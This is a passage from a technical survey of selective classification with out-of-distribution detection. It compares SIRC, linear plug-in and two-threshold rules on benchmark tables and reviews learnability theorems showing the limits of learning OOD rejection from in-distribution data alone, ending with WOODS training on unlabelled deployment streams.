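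To see how much information the features of larger networks contain, the paper trained a linear classifier on them with the true ID and OOD labels. Even with features from a very large vision transformer, this classifier had an error (one minus AUROC) of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The paper goes too far in calling this error irreducible for any method that uses the features, because non-linear scores such as Mahalanobis could do better than a linear classifier. But existing scores, which have no OOD labels to learn from, did worse.

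The objection to scores based on the logits is that they confuse uncertainty about which label is right with uncertainty about whether the input is ID. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Networks are much less certain about these photographs than about other ID images, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. The scores also fail when a network is confident about an OOD input. On a set of striped textures, they did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks and several OOD sets, the average FPR@95 of MSP, Max Logit, Energy and entropy was above 60%.

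The paper argues that measuring only the uncertainty that more training data would reduce does not solve the problem either. As ID data grows without limit, the network's parameters become certain and this uncertainty disappears, but OOD inputs still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew. Jaeger and colleagues had also found that scores meant to isolate this uncertainty had no consistent advantage on shifted data.

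Krumpl and colleagues found that every detector beat guessing on a standard network. This partly answers the paper by showing that these scores can work in practice, but the objection that nothing guarantees they will remains. The paper acknowledges that they sometimes achieve reasonable benchmark results.

The two failures of logit-based scores have different consequences for a selector. Uncertainty about the label estimates the conditional risk r(x) in the optimal rule, so it is the right quantity for finding ID errors, even though it is the wrong one for recognizing OOD inputs. If a photograph shows both a keyboard and a mouse and the test accepts only one label, the prediction has a fair chance of counting as an error, so a selector may be right to reject the photograph. The striped textures are a problem for both detectors and selectors. When a network confidently gives one of them an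 ImageNet label, the estimated r(x) is low, and the selector will reject the image only if it has a good estimate of the likelihood ratio g(x).

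## Combining a confidence score with an OOD score

MSP separates correct from incorrect ID predictions well, and scores computed from the network's features catch some OOD inputs that MSP misses, so researchers have tried combining the two. They have multiplied the scores, added them, and given each its own threshold. All three methods work on an already trained classifier and change only which of its predictions are accepted.

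### SIRC's product rule

Xia and Bouganis proposed the multiplying version in 2022 and called it Softmax Information Retaining Combination, or SIRC. It takes a confidence score such as MSP and an OOD score s, which should be higher for ID inputs. With MSP, the combined score is

C(x) = −(1 − MSP(x)) · (1 + exp(−b·(s(x) − a)))

and the selector accepts x when C(x) is above a threshold. The factor 1 − MSP is the network's own estimate of its chance of error. The other factor is a multiplier that stays close to one while the features look normal and grows exponentially as s falls.

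Setting the constants a and b requires only ID data. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the mean of s on ID inputs, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. The multiplier then depends only on how many standard deviations s is above or below its ID mean. It is 1.05 when s equals that mean, 2 when s is three standard deviations below it, and 8.4 when s is five below.

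An input with an MSP of 0.9 and an average s therefore scores −0.105. If s is five standard deviations below average, the score falls to −0.839, the same as for an input with an average s and an MSP of about 0.2. But at an MSP of 0.999, the same drop in s lowers the score only from −0.001 to −0.008, equivalent to lowering the MSP to 0.992. The table lists more of these equivalent MSPs, which are the MSPs that would give the same score if s were average.

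| MSP | s is 3 SDs low | s is 5 SDs low | s is 8 SDs low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.20 | below 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | below 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.86 |

"Below 0" means the input ranks beneath every input with average features, whatever their MSP. At an MSP of 0.999, an input still ranks ahead of an ordinary photograph with an MSP of 0.85 even if its features are eight standard deviations low. If the softmax rounds the MSP to exactly 1, which Jaeger and colleagues found can happen in 32-bit precision, C is zero, the highest possible score, regardless of the features.

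SIRC thus accepts OOD inputs that the network labels with near certainty. A linear rule can reject them because it subtracts the same amount at any level of confidence. If the penalty for unusual features is 0.7, an MSP of 0.9 drops to 0.2 and an MSP of 0.999 drops to about 0.3.

### When multiplying makes sense

Xia and Bouganis chose this behaviour because they assume that s does not separate errors from correct predictions, so using s to reorder confident ID inputs would reject correct predictions for no benefit. With MSP on the horizontal axis and s on the vertical axis, SIRC's boundary between accepting and rejecting is an S-shaped curve. It is almost vertical where the features look normal, so selection there depends on MSP alone. As s falls, the boundary bends towards an MSP of 1.

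The SIRC paper compares its method with two earlier combinations, ViM and GradNorm. ViM adds Residual to Energy, which produces a straight decision boundary, so it has to lose some ability to rank errors in order to catch more OOD inputs. GradNorm in effect multiplies a softmax score by s, the size of the feature vector. The ranking from a plain product can change if a constant is added to every value of s. SIRC avoids this by measuring s relative to its ID mean.

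SIRC can also be compared with the optimal rule. Writing r for 1 − MSP and reversing the sign, its score is

r + r·exp(−b·(s − a))

while the optimal score is r + μ·g, with μ set by the costs. The two are the same if g is proportional to r·exp(−b·(s − a)). This would be true if low confidence and strange features were separate pieces of evidence that an input is OOD, each multiplying the odds. For an off-the-shelf feature score this is a reasonable guess, since MSP is itself a fair OOD detector and s probably misses some of what it picks up.

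It is a poor guess if s is already a full estimate of the likelihood ratio, because such an estimate accounts for what the network's confidence reveals about the input's origin. Multiplying by r then counts that evidence twice. Franc and colleagues and Narasimhan and colleagues both point out that SIRC is not optimal when the two scores it combines are ideal.

### SIRC with good and bad second scores

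Xia and Bouganis (2024) tested SIRC on three CNN architectures trained on ImageNet-200, with five training runs per architecture and ten OOD sets. They set s to the size of the feature vector, the negative of Residual, or the negative of the KNN distance. These are AUROCs in percent for ResNet-50, with the classifier's correct predictions as the group that should score higher.

| Score | Against errors | Against OOD, average | Against noise images | Against iNaturalist |
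|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 94.2 |
| Residual | 47.6 | 58.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| SIRC (MSP and Residual) | 90.4 | 92.9 | 98.2 | 94.1 |
| ViM (Energy and Residual) | 80.6 | 92.9 | 99.8 | 90.1 |

SIRC and ViM are equally good on average at separating correct predictions from OOD inputs, but ViM is ten points worse at separating them from errors. In the iNaturalist column, the second score, Residual, is worse than guessing. SIRC still scores only 0.1 points below MSP there, while ViM scores 90.1%, compared with 94.1% for Energy without Residual.

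None of the second scores helped with near-OOD images. On a set of ImageNet classes chosen to resemble the training classes, such as crickets for a network trained to recognize grasshoppers, SIRC's AUROC stayed within 0.1 points of MSP's. The average gain comes from OOD sets such as textures and noise.

Different second scores also suit different OOD sets, and an operator cannot know in advance which kind will arrive. Xia and Bouganis therefore extended the method to SIRC+, which has one multiplier for each of several second scores:

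C(x) = −(1 − MSP(x)) · Π_m (1 + exp(−b_m·(s_m(x) − a_m)))

An OOD input loses rank if even one of the scores detects it. On frames from colonoscopy videos, for instance, Residual was useless but the KNN distance was not. SIRC+ improved on MSP-like scores more consistently across the ten sets than SIRC did with any single second score, but its ranking of ID errors got slightly worse because the small disturbances from each multiplier add up.

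### The linear rule and the problem of units

The linear rule copies the form of the optimal selector. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* calls its version a black-box plug-in, because it takes any existing confidence score and any existing OOD score and puts them where r and g belong. It assumes that the OOD score s estimates p_ID/p_OOD, which is 1/g, so the selector accepts when

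(1 − MSP(x)) + μ/s(x) ≤ λ

where μ and λ depend on the costs. If both scores are exact, this is the best possible selector. If they are only close, the paper proves that the selector is close to the best one. The extra loss is at most a constant multiple of two average errors added together, one in the estimated class probabilities and the other in the estimate of p_ID/(p_ID + p_OOD).

The proof is little help with the usual OOD scores because they don't estimate that ratio. The size of a feature vector and the distance to the nearest neighbour are both in arbitrary units. An OOD detector can ignore the units because it uses only the order of the scores, but the sum of an OOD score and a confidence score depends on their actual values.

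A score equal to √g, for example, ranks inputs exactly as g does, so it has the same AUROC and is a perfect OOD score by that measure. In the example with three photographs, where the weight on g was 0.25, the optimal scores were 0.55 for the tabby in long grass and 0.425 for the blurred pet. Using √g with the same weight gives 0.40 for the tabby and 0.48 for the blurred pet, so the selector rejects them in the opposite order. A different weight could restore the order of these two, but no single weight turns √g into g for every input.

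Franc and colleagues' results on ImageNet show how much the result of adding two scores can depend on their units. They added each of several published OOD scores to 1 − MSP without tuning the weight on test data, and measured AuSRT, the area under the SCOD risk curve. With ODIN, a version of MSP that rescales the logits and perturbs the input, the sum was within 0.1 points of MSP alone on all five OOD sets. With ASH, which prunes the features, the sum was within 0.3 points of ASH alone. In both cases, one score had apparently dominated the sum.

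Neither rule was clearly better with such scores. SIRC with GradNorm as the second score had the lowest AuSRT on the two near-OOD sets. On the three far-OOD sets, the lowest AuSRT came from linear sums with ASH or with ReAct, which clips unusually large features.

### The black-box plug-in on ImageNet

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the plug-in on ImageNet with a pre-trained ResNet-101, eight OOD sets, and equal numbers of ID and OOD images. The figures below are areas under the curve of risk against rejection rate, so lower is better. An accepted OOD input counts three times as much towards the risk as an accepted ID error.

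| OOD set | MSP | SIRC, Residual | Plug-in, Residual | Plug-in, feature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| LSUN | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| CelebA | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Colorectal | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
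| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The plug-in with Residual did best on the first five sets but worse than MSP on the last three. Its average over the eight sets is 0.208, against 0.209 for SIRC with the same second score and 0.233 for MSP. The two combinations improved on MSP by about the same amount on average, but the plug-in was as much as 0.053 worse than MSP on a single set, while SIRC was never more than 0.002 worse.

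With feature size as the OOD score, the plug-in was worse than MSP on all eight sets. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute weak results on this benchmark to OOD scores that don't detect the OOD images very well. That can only be part of the reason, because SIRC used the same feature size and was at most 0.007 worse than MSP on any set, while the plug-in was up to 0.096 worse. A poor OOD score evidently does more harm when it is added to the confidence score, as in the plug-in, than when the two are multiplied, as in SIRC.

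In one of the CIFAR-100 experiments, the same plug-in with feature size as the OOD score beat SIRC with the same score on all seven OOD sets. On house numbers, for example, it scored 0.196 against SIRC's 0.254. The formula was the same in the two experiments, but the network and images were different, which changed the range of the feature sizes. An operator who adopts the plug-in because of its CIFAR-100 results could end up with a selector worse than plain MSP.

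### What happens when the likelihood ratio is good

To compare the two rules without the problem of units, Franc and colleagues estimated g itself by training a logistic regression on features from an ImageNet ResNet-50. They trained it on ID images and up to half of the images in each OOD set, and tested on the rest. Few operators have a clean sample of the OOD inputs they will meet, so this experiment tests the rules under favourable conditions and is not a method to deploy. Ratios learned from unlabelled mixtures are covered later. The table gives AuSRT in percent (lower is better), with equal weights on the two terms of the SCOD risk.

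| Selector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Estimated g alone | 14.1 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 14.0 |
| SIRC, standard settings | 13.2 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Linear, weight from the formula | 6.1 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| SIRC, tuned on test data | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear, tuned on test data | 5.9 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

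On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, the linear rule's AuSRT was less than half that of either score alone. The feature scores in Xia and Bouganis's experiments hardly helped with near-OOD images, but this result suggests that the problem was those particular scores rather than combining two scores.

Without tuning, the linear rule beat SIRC on every set, by 1.2 to 7.1 points. Tuning nearly closed the gap on every set except Textures, where the linear rule still led by 3.2 points. The linear rule kept a lead of 0.4 to 0.7 points on three other sets, and SIRC moved just ahead on NINCO. Most of SIRC's deficit therefore came from its standard settings, not the product form.

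SIRC's standard settings may work poorly for a likelihood ratio. They use the mean and standard deviation of s, which works when scores are spread roughly symmetrically. But a good estimate of g is close to zero for most ID inputs and very large for a few. Those few large values inflate the standard deviation, which makes b small, so SIRC responds too weakly to all the other inputs.

The untuned rows matter more to an operator, because tuning needs labelled OOD data from the stream. The linear rule lost at most 1.6 points when its weight came from the formula instead of tuning, whereas SIRC lost up to 6.7 with its standard settings. But the formula is correct only when the score estimates g.

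### The 2026 re-test

Li and colleagues retested SIRC and the black-box plug-in on mixed sets of ID and OOD images. They used two models, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a DeiT-B vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AURC on these sets, counting accepted OOD inputs as errors.

| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
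| MSP | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| SIRC, feature size | 0.199 | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| SIRC, Residual | 0.199 | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.103 |
| Plug-in, feature size | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.244 | 0.102 |
| Plug-in, Residual | 0.199 | 0.357 | 0.245 | 0.103 |

On CIFAR-100, SIRC did slightly better than MSP. On ImageNet, neither method beat MSP on near-OOD or far-OOD images, whichever second score it used. SIRC with entropy in place of MSP was one of the stronger versions in Xia and Bouganis's tests, but here it did even worse, at 0.264 or more on near-OOD images and 0.119 on far-OOD ones.

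The plug-in with feature size had almost exactly the same AURC as MSP on CIFAR-100. The problem of units seems to be the cause again, this time because it makes the OOD term too small to affect the ranking.

The losses on ImageNet show that the earlier gains don't carry over to every network, but they are small and come from a single network, so they don't show that combining scores is harmful. Xia and Bouganis had tested only CNNs, as had Narasimhan and colleagues. In a transformer like DeiT-B, a normalization step just before the final layer gives all feature vectors roughly similar lengths, so length probably contains less information about whether an input is in-distribution. That wouldn't explain why Residual also failed.

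### Two separate thresholds

Li and colleagues' own system avoids the problem of units by setting separate thresholds for MSP and the OOD score s. Each threshold uses only the order of the inputs on one score, so √g would work exactly as well as g. But separate thresholds make the acceptance region a rectangle in the plane of r and g instead of the optimal triangle.

It also has two thresholds to set. With ID data alone, an operator can find many pairs of thresholds that accept 90% of ID inputs. One pair might reject only by MSP, another only by s, and a third some inputs by each. An operator who chose among these pairs using labelled ID data would nearly always reject by MSP, since that removes the most errors. The operator would need OOD data to measure how many OOD inputs rejecting by s would catch in exchange.

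Li and colleagues kept MSP as the confidence score and paired it with a range of OOD scores. The table gives the DS-AURC for MSP alone and then with an OOD score added. Since DS-AURC uses the best thresholds on the test set, the gains are upper limits.

| Network and ID data | OOD score added to MSP | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | KNN | 0.202 → 0.197 | 0.368 → 0.335 |
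| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | GRAM | 0.202 → 0.201 | 0.368 → 0.313 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Mahalanobis | 0.241 → 0.226 | 0.098 → 0.077 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | ReAct | 0.168 → 0.146 | 0.048 → 0.039 |

A second threshold helped proportionally more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. With GRAM on CIFAR-100, it lowered the far-OOD figure by 15% and left the near-OOD figure almost unchanged. Li and colleagues conclude that OOD scores bring only marginal benefits on near-OOD data. The smaller network's results fit that conclusion, but for DINOv3, a large vision transformer that they fine-tuned on ImageNet, the near-OOD figure fell by 13%.

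On its own, GRAM was the worst of all the scores on the CIFAR-100 far-OOD sets, with an AURC of 0.549, but it was the most helpful when used only to screen out the strangest inputs. How well a score selects on its own is therefore a poor guide to its value as a second score. The DeiT-B result also shows that the network's features contained useful information about OOD inputs, even though SIRC and the plug-in failed to exploit it with the second scores they used.

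Li and colleagues also swapped the roles of the scores and found that ViM did very badly as the confidence score. This result can't be right, because an input has to pass both thresholds whichever score is called the confidence score. Yet the near-OOD DS-AURC was 0.198 with MSP as the confidence score and ViM as the OOD score, and 0.673 with the roles swapped. Using ViM for both gave 0.680, when ViM alone had an AURC of 0.271, which contradicts the paper's proof that a second threshold never makes the figure worse. The program's search for thresholds must have been faulty in that experiment. The main results, which always use MSP as the confidence score, show no such contradiction.

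### Do the thresholds transfer?

In the experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and tested on handwritten digits. Combining MSP and ReAct still worked slightly better than using either score alone, but the thresholds transferred badly. In the best pair of thresholds, the minimum MSP was 0.927 on the validation data but only 0.371 on the test data, where the limit on ReAct was also somewhat looser. ReAct was probably better at screening out digits than CIFAR-10 photographs. With most of the digits gone, a strict MSP threshold mainly rejected correct predictions.

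This difficulty also arises with linear rules and SIRC. How much a rule should rely on the confidence score depends on how much the OOD score already contributes, which varies with the OOD inputs. The right scale of g in a linear rule is therefore uncertain, as are the right values of a and b in SIRC. SIRC's standard settings make the same assumption about every stream, which is convenient but sometimes hurts performance, as the ImageNet results show.

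### Training a better classifier

The methods so far take the trained network as given, but changing how it is trained can matter as much as the choice of combination. SURE+, a training recipe from Li and colleagues, needs no OOD images. It trains on ordinary images, blends of two training images, and images mixed with textures. It also uses an optimizer that favours solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect, and it averages the weights during training.

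On CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP as the only score, the AURC fell from 0.202 to 0.173 on near-OOD data and from 0.368 to 0.314 on far-OOD data. The near-OOD improvement was several times larger than any from adding a second threshold to the standard network, and the far-OOD improvement was about equal to the largest of those. Adding KNN as a second score to SURE+ lowered the far-OOD AURC further, to 0.253, though again with thresholds chosen on the test set.

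Part of the gain comes from making fewer errors. The ranking also improved, with MSP's AUROC for OOD detection rising from 80.8% to 82.1% on near-OOD data and from 79.3% to 83.0% on far-OOD data. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better ranking. SURE, the recipe from which Li and colleagues developed SURE+, was designed to improve the ranking of ID errors. It raised accuracy to 80.6%, but the far-OOD AURC with MSP worsened from 0.368 to 0.393.

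## What clean in-distribution data cannot teach

An operator with only labelled ID data can estimate the conditional risk r(x) by checking which predictions are right. They can also set an acceptance threshold, since one that accepts 90% of held-out ID inputs should accept about 90% of future ID inputs. But they have no direct way to estimate the likelihood ratio g(x), which compares ID inputs with OOD inputs, because they have no OOD inputs. Learning theory can be used to determine whether a better algorithm could estimate g(x) without them.

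### PAC learnability

A task is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will probably return an answer close to the best one, whatever distribution the data come from. For instance, if the goal is an error rate within two percentage points of the best, with 95% probability, then some fixed number of examples is enough for every possible distribution.

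The algorithm picks its answer from a fixed set called the hypothesis class. Ordinary classification is learnable when this class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many ways its members can divide a set of inputs.

Franc and colleagues extend the definition to SCOD. The algorithm receives m labelled ID examples and returns a classifier h_m and a selector c_m. With probability at least 1 − δ, they must satisfy

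R(h_m, c_m) − R(h*, c*) ≤ ε1 and TPR(c_m) ≥ t − ε2

Here R is the SCOD risk, (1 − w)·e/TPR + w·FPR; t is the minimum ID acceptance rate; and h* and c* are the best classifier and selector. The same m has to work for every ID distribution, every OOD distribution and every OOD share. Franc and colleagues prove that no hypothesis class with two different selectors is learnable in this sense. If the class has only one selector, the algorithm only has to learn a classifier, which is the ordinary task.

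### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose the ID inputs are pets, half cats and half rabbits. The classifier never confuses the two, and the selector must accept at least half of the ID inputs. If the OOD inputs are wildcats that look exactly like the cats, the best selector accepts only the rabbits. If they are hares that look exactly like the rabbits, the best selector accepts only the cats. In both cases, it accepts half of the ID inputs and no OOD inputs.

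The training data contain only pets, and every pet photograph is equally likely in both worlds, so the algorithm has to behave the same way in both, however many photographs it gets. Suppose its selector accepts a fraction a of the inputs that look like cats and a fraction b of those that look like rabbits. To accept half of the pets, it needs a + b ≥ 1. But its FPR is a in the wildcat world and b in the hare world, so in at least one of them it accepts half or more of the OOD inputs.

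Allowing the algorithm to fail occasionally doesn't help either. If it succeeded with 90% probability in each world, at least 80% of the time it would return a selector that was nearly the best in both worlds, but no such selector exists.

The result gets worse when the OOD inputs could resemble any of a larger number of breeds. Suppose there are five equally common breeds, the OOD inputs look like one of them, and the selector must accept 80% of pets. An operator who knew which breed it was could reject that breed and accept no OOD inputs. Without that knowledge, the FPR averages at least 80% over the five possibilities, no better than rejecting a fifth of the stream at random.

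The proof in the supplement to Franc and colleagues' paper instead turns SCOD into a task with a fixed loss for each kind of mistake, then applies an older theorem about OOD detection. This step seems to have a gap. The proof sets the loss for rejecting an ID input equal to the selector's threshold, which varies with the two distributions, but the older theorem keeps the losses fixed.

The gap matters only for odd hypothesis classes. One such class has a single classifier and two selectors, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. Only the first meets the minimum ID acceptance rate, so an algorithm can always choose the best selector in the class without any data. (The printed definition compares the result with the best selector of any kind, but by that standard even a class with one selector isn't learnable, contrary to the paper's claim.) The example with wildcats and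 hares requires only a class with selectors that can reject either group, and any class worth using has them.

### The earlier result for OOD detection

Fang, Li and colleagues proved the older theorem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In their task, the system gives each input either a class label or the label "OOD", and the risk counts both wrong labels on ID inputs and missed OOD inputs. If the distributions are unrestricted, the task isn't learnable for any hypothesis class containing two classifiers that disagree about which inputs to call OOD.

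Their argument relies on a different obstacle, the unknown OOD share. For any fixed system, the risk is

(1 − π) · (risk on ID inputs) + π · (risk on OOD inputs)

which is a straight line when plotted against π. The algorithm cannot see π, so it can be close to the best at every π only if the lowest achievable risk is also a straight line. When ID and OOD inputs overlap, it usually isn't. In the wildcat world, with a loss of one for every mistake, accepting everything has a risk of π, and rejecting everything that looks like a cat has a risk of (1 − π)/2. If 10% of the stream is OOD, these risks are 10% and 45%. If 60% is OOD, they are 60% and 20%. The algorithm has to choose between them without knowing π, so it can fail even if somebody tells it that the OOD inputs are wildcats.

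SCOD with a minimum ID acceptance rate avoids this obstacle because π doesn't appear in the objective. AUROC doesn't depend on π either, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, with no restriction on the distributions, an algorithm can't learn a good ranking unless all the scores in the class order every pair of inputs the same way. The best possible AUROC is 75% in both the wildcat and hare worlds, but any score learned from the pets alone averages 50% over the two.

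### Assumptions that make learning possible

In all these examples, some OOD inputs are identical to ID ones. Fang and colleagues showed that detection can't always be learned from ID data even when no input can come from both distributions, so that a perfect detector exists. Their result covers most hypothesis classes with a finite VC dimension, including those of ordinary neural networks.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the negative result to every hypothesis class and to non-uniform learning, a weaker kind of learning in which the number of examples needed can depend on the distribution. One class they use consists of detectors that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If every OOD input is the same number, the class contains a perfect detector. But any finite sample of ID numbers leaves out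 infinitely many others, so a learner can't tell from it which number to reject. The class has a VC dimension of 1, so it disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the class contains a perfect detector.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below π(1 − π), where π is the fraction of the stream that is OOD. When π is 20%, this bound is 16%, and accepting every input already achieves a risk of 20%.

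Stronger assumptions do make learning possible. Garov and Chaudhuri's results, below, are for detection alone and ignore the class labels.

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size can depend on the distribution? | Learnable with one sample size for all distributions? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least τ between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Only if the ID region has a known maximum width |
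| No overlap, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Only if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If the gap τ between ID and OOD inputs is known, the algorithm can accept any input within τ of a training input, since none of these can be OOD. As the training set grows, the accepted region fills the ID region. The KNN score works in much the same way, and Fang and colleagues show that KNN detection converges to the right answer under a similar assumption.

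A gap is plausible when the OOD inputs are obviously different, such as handwritten digits sent to a pet classifier. Garov and Chaudhuri also expect a gap in the features of a suitably trained network. But whether there is one depends on what the network has learned. In the earlier experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats.

Even where there is a gap, filling the ID region can take more data than anyone could collect. Covering a square with sides of 10τ takes at least 32 discs of radius τ, while covering a ten-dimensional cube with the same sides takes at least 3.9 billion balls of that radius. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, which must reduce the amount of data needed, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

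The smoothness assumption allows near-OOD inputs with no gap between them and ID inputs. If the ID density is zero wherever OOD inputs occur and can't rise faster than a known limit, then few ID inputs lie close to OOD ones. An algorithm can accept only the regions where it estimates a high ID density and still reject few ID inputs. This is probably the most natural of the assumptions for near-OOD images, but the operator has to know the limit beforehand, and densities of photographs are very hard to estimate.

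Convexity means that any average of two inputs from the ID region is also in the region. This is implausible for raw images, because averaging the pixels of two pet photographs gives something like a double exposure. Convexity is also less useful than it looks. In Garov and Chaudhuri's example, nearly all ID inputs lie on the edge of a circle, and a polygon drawn through any finite number of them misses almost the whole edge.

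These assumptions are even harder to apply to text. Two sentences have no average, so smoothness and convexity make sense only for numerical features computed from the text. The same short message can also be either in-distribution or out-of-distribution. "Please cancel it" might refer to a bank card, which a bank's classifier has a label for, or to a gym membership, which it doesn't.

Fang and colleagues also show that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, detection with a large enough neural network is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Every digital image format meets this condition, but the number can be very large. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. In the worst case, the training set would have to include a sizeable fraction of all possible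 images.

Some of Fang and colleagues' positive results also don't carry over to SCOD. One group of theorems assumes that mislabeling an ID input is no worse than rejecting it, so there is no reason to reject ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Another assumes that some member of the hypothesis class makes no mistakes on ID or OOD inputs, which makes SCOD and OOD detection the same task.

A more general condition, which they call compatibility, explains what all the examples have in common. It requires that, for each possible ID distribution, a single member of the class be nearly the best both on ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might come with them. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when there are only finitely many possible ID distributions. Wildcats and hares violate it because no single selector is good for both.

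### Harder than detection, but more forgiving

In the worst case, SCOD is at least as hard as OOD detection because it includes it as a special case. If the classifier is always right on ID inputs, r(x) is zero everywhere and only OOD inputs are left to reject. An algorithm that could learn SCOD for all distributions could therefore also learn OOD detection.

If the classifier makes errors, the selector also needs r(x), which must be on the same scale as g(x) because the optimal selector adds the two. A detector needs only the order of g(x), so √g would work as well as g, but using √g in a selector could make it accept or reject the wrong inputs, as in the earlier example.

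On a particular stream, though, SCOD can be much easier than OOD detection. Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 ID inputs wrong, and all the OOD inputs look exactly like those 200. A detector can't reject the OOD inputs without also rejecting a fifth of the ID ones. A selector should reject both groups anyway, so if the required ID acceptance rate is no higher than 80%, it can accept the other 800 inputs and make no mistakes.

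Overlap between ID and OOD inputs therefore harms a selector only where the classifier is usually right. Similarly, g needs to be accurate only where r is low, because the selector rejects any input whose r alone exceeds the threshold, regardless of g.

A selector also doesn't have to tell errors apart from OOD inputs. That is often the hardest part of detection, and it was the part where MSP did worst in Krumpl and colleagues' study.

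### Why some methods work anyway

The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every distribution, but a method that uses only ID data may still do well on the OOD inputs a particular system receives. Such a method depends on an assumption about those inputs, stated or not. Using MSP alone is reasonable if OOD inputs tend to resemble the inputs the classifier gets wrong, because the same selector is then good for every distribution consistent with that assumption. KNN needs OOD inputs to lie far from the training data, and a density threshold needs them to be spread fairly evenly.

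Franc and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 show that different assumptions suit different OOD data. The table gives AuSRT in percent, and lower is better.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | House numbers | Textures | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.9 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 12.1 |
| ODIN | 15.0 | 12.2 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| ASH | 15.9 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
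| ViM | 18.3 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 15.5 |
| KNN | 15.1 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 12.0 |

Among the published scores tested, a different one comes first on each of the five OOD sets. KNN is within 0.4 points of the best on every set but CIFAR-10, and those small gaps could be chance. ODIN beats MSP by 2.9 points on handwritten digits but loses to it by 2.9 points on photographs of house numbers, although both sets consist of digits. That reversal is too large to be chance.

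Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that OOD detectors succeed in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties. This is plausible, but it means that a good benchmark result depends partly on the benchmark's OOD data. An operator with only ID data can measure the ID acceptance rate and the error rate on accepted ID inputs, but not the FPR, and so can't check whether a score's assumption holds for the stream the system will receive. Checking this requires inputs from that stream, though they don't need labels.

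## Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A deployed classifier can record the inputs it receives, and some of them will be the kind of OOD inputs the selector has to reject. But ID inputs arrive in the same stream, and none of the inputs are labelled as ID or OOD. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) proposed training on this unlabelled mixture instead of on OOD images collected elsewhere. Later work has used the mixture to estimate the likelihood ratio g(x) itself.

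### Training a detector on the mixture

WOODS, a method by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, trains a network to accept as few recorded inputs as possible while still accepting 95% of labelled ID inputs and keeping the classification loss below a limit.

Rejecting recorded inputs is a useful goal even though most of them are ID. If two detectors accept the same share of ID inputs, the one that accepts fewer recorded inputs also accepts fewer OOD inputs. Suppose 1,000 recorded inputs include 100 OOD ones, and two detectors each accept 95% of the 900 ID inputs, or 855. If the first accepts 905 recorded inputs in total and the second 865, the first accepted 50 OOD inputs and the second only 10. The second detector is better, and we can tell this from the totals without knowing which inputs were OOD or how many there were.

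To test WOODS, Katz-Samuels and colleagues used half of the CIFAR-100 training images as labelled data and mixed the other half with OOD images, which made up 10% of the mixture. The table gives FPR@95 in percent.

| OOD test images | MSP | WOODS, same OOD source in the mixture | WOODS, random images in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 84.6 | 0.5 | 71.7 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 82.4 | 0.4 | 59.3 |
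| LSUN scenes, cropped | 66.5 | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| Textures | 83.3 | 17.9 | 61.4 |
| Places | 82.8 | 37.9 | 64.2 |

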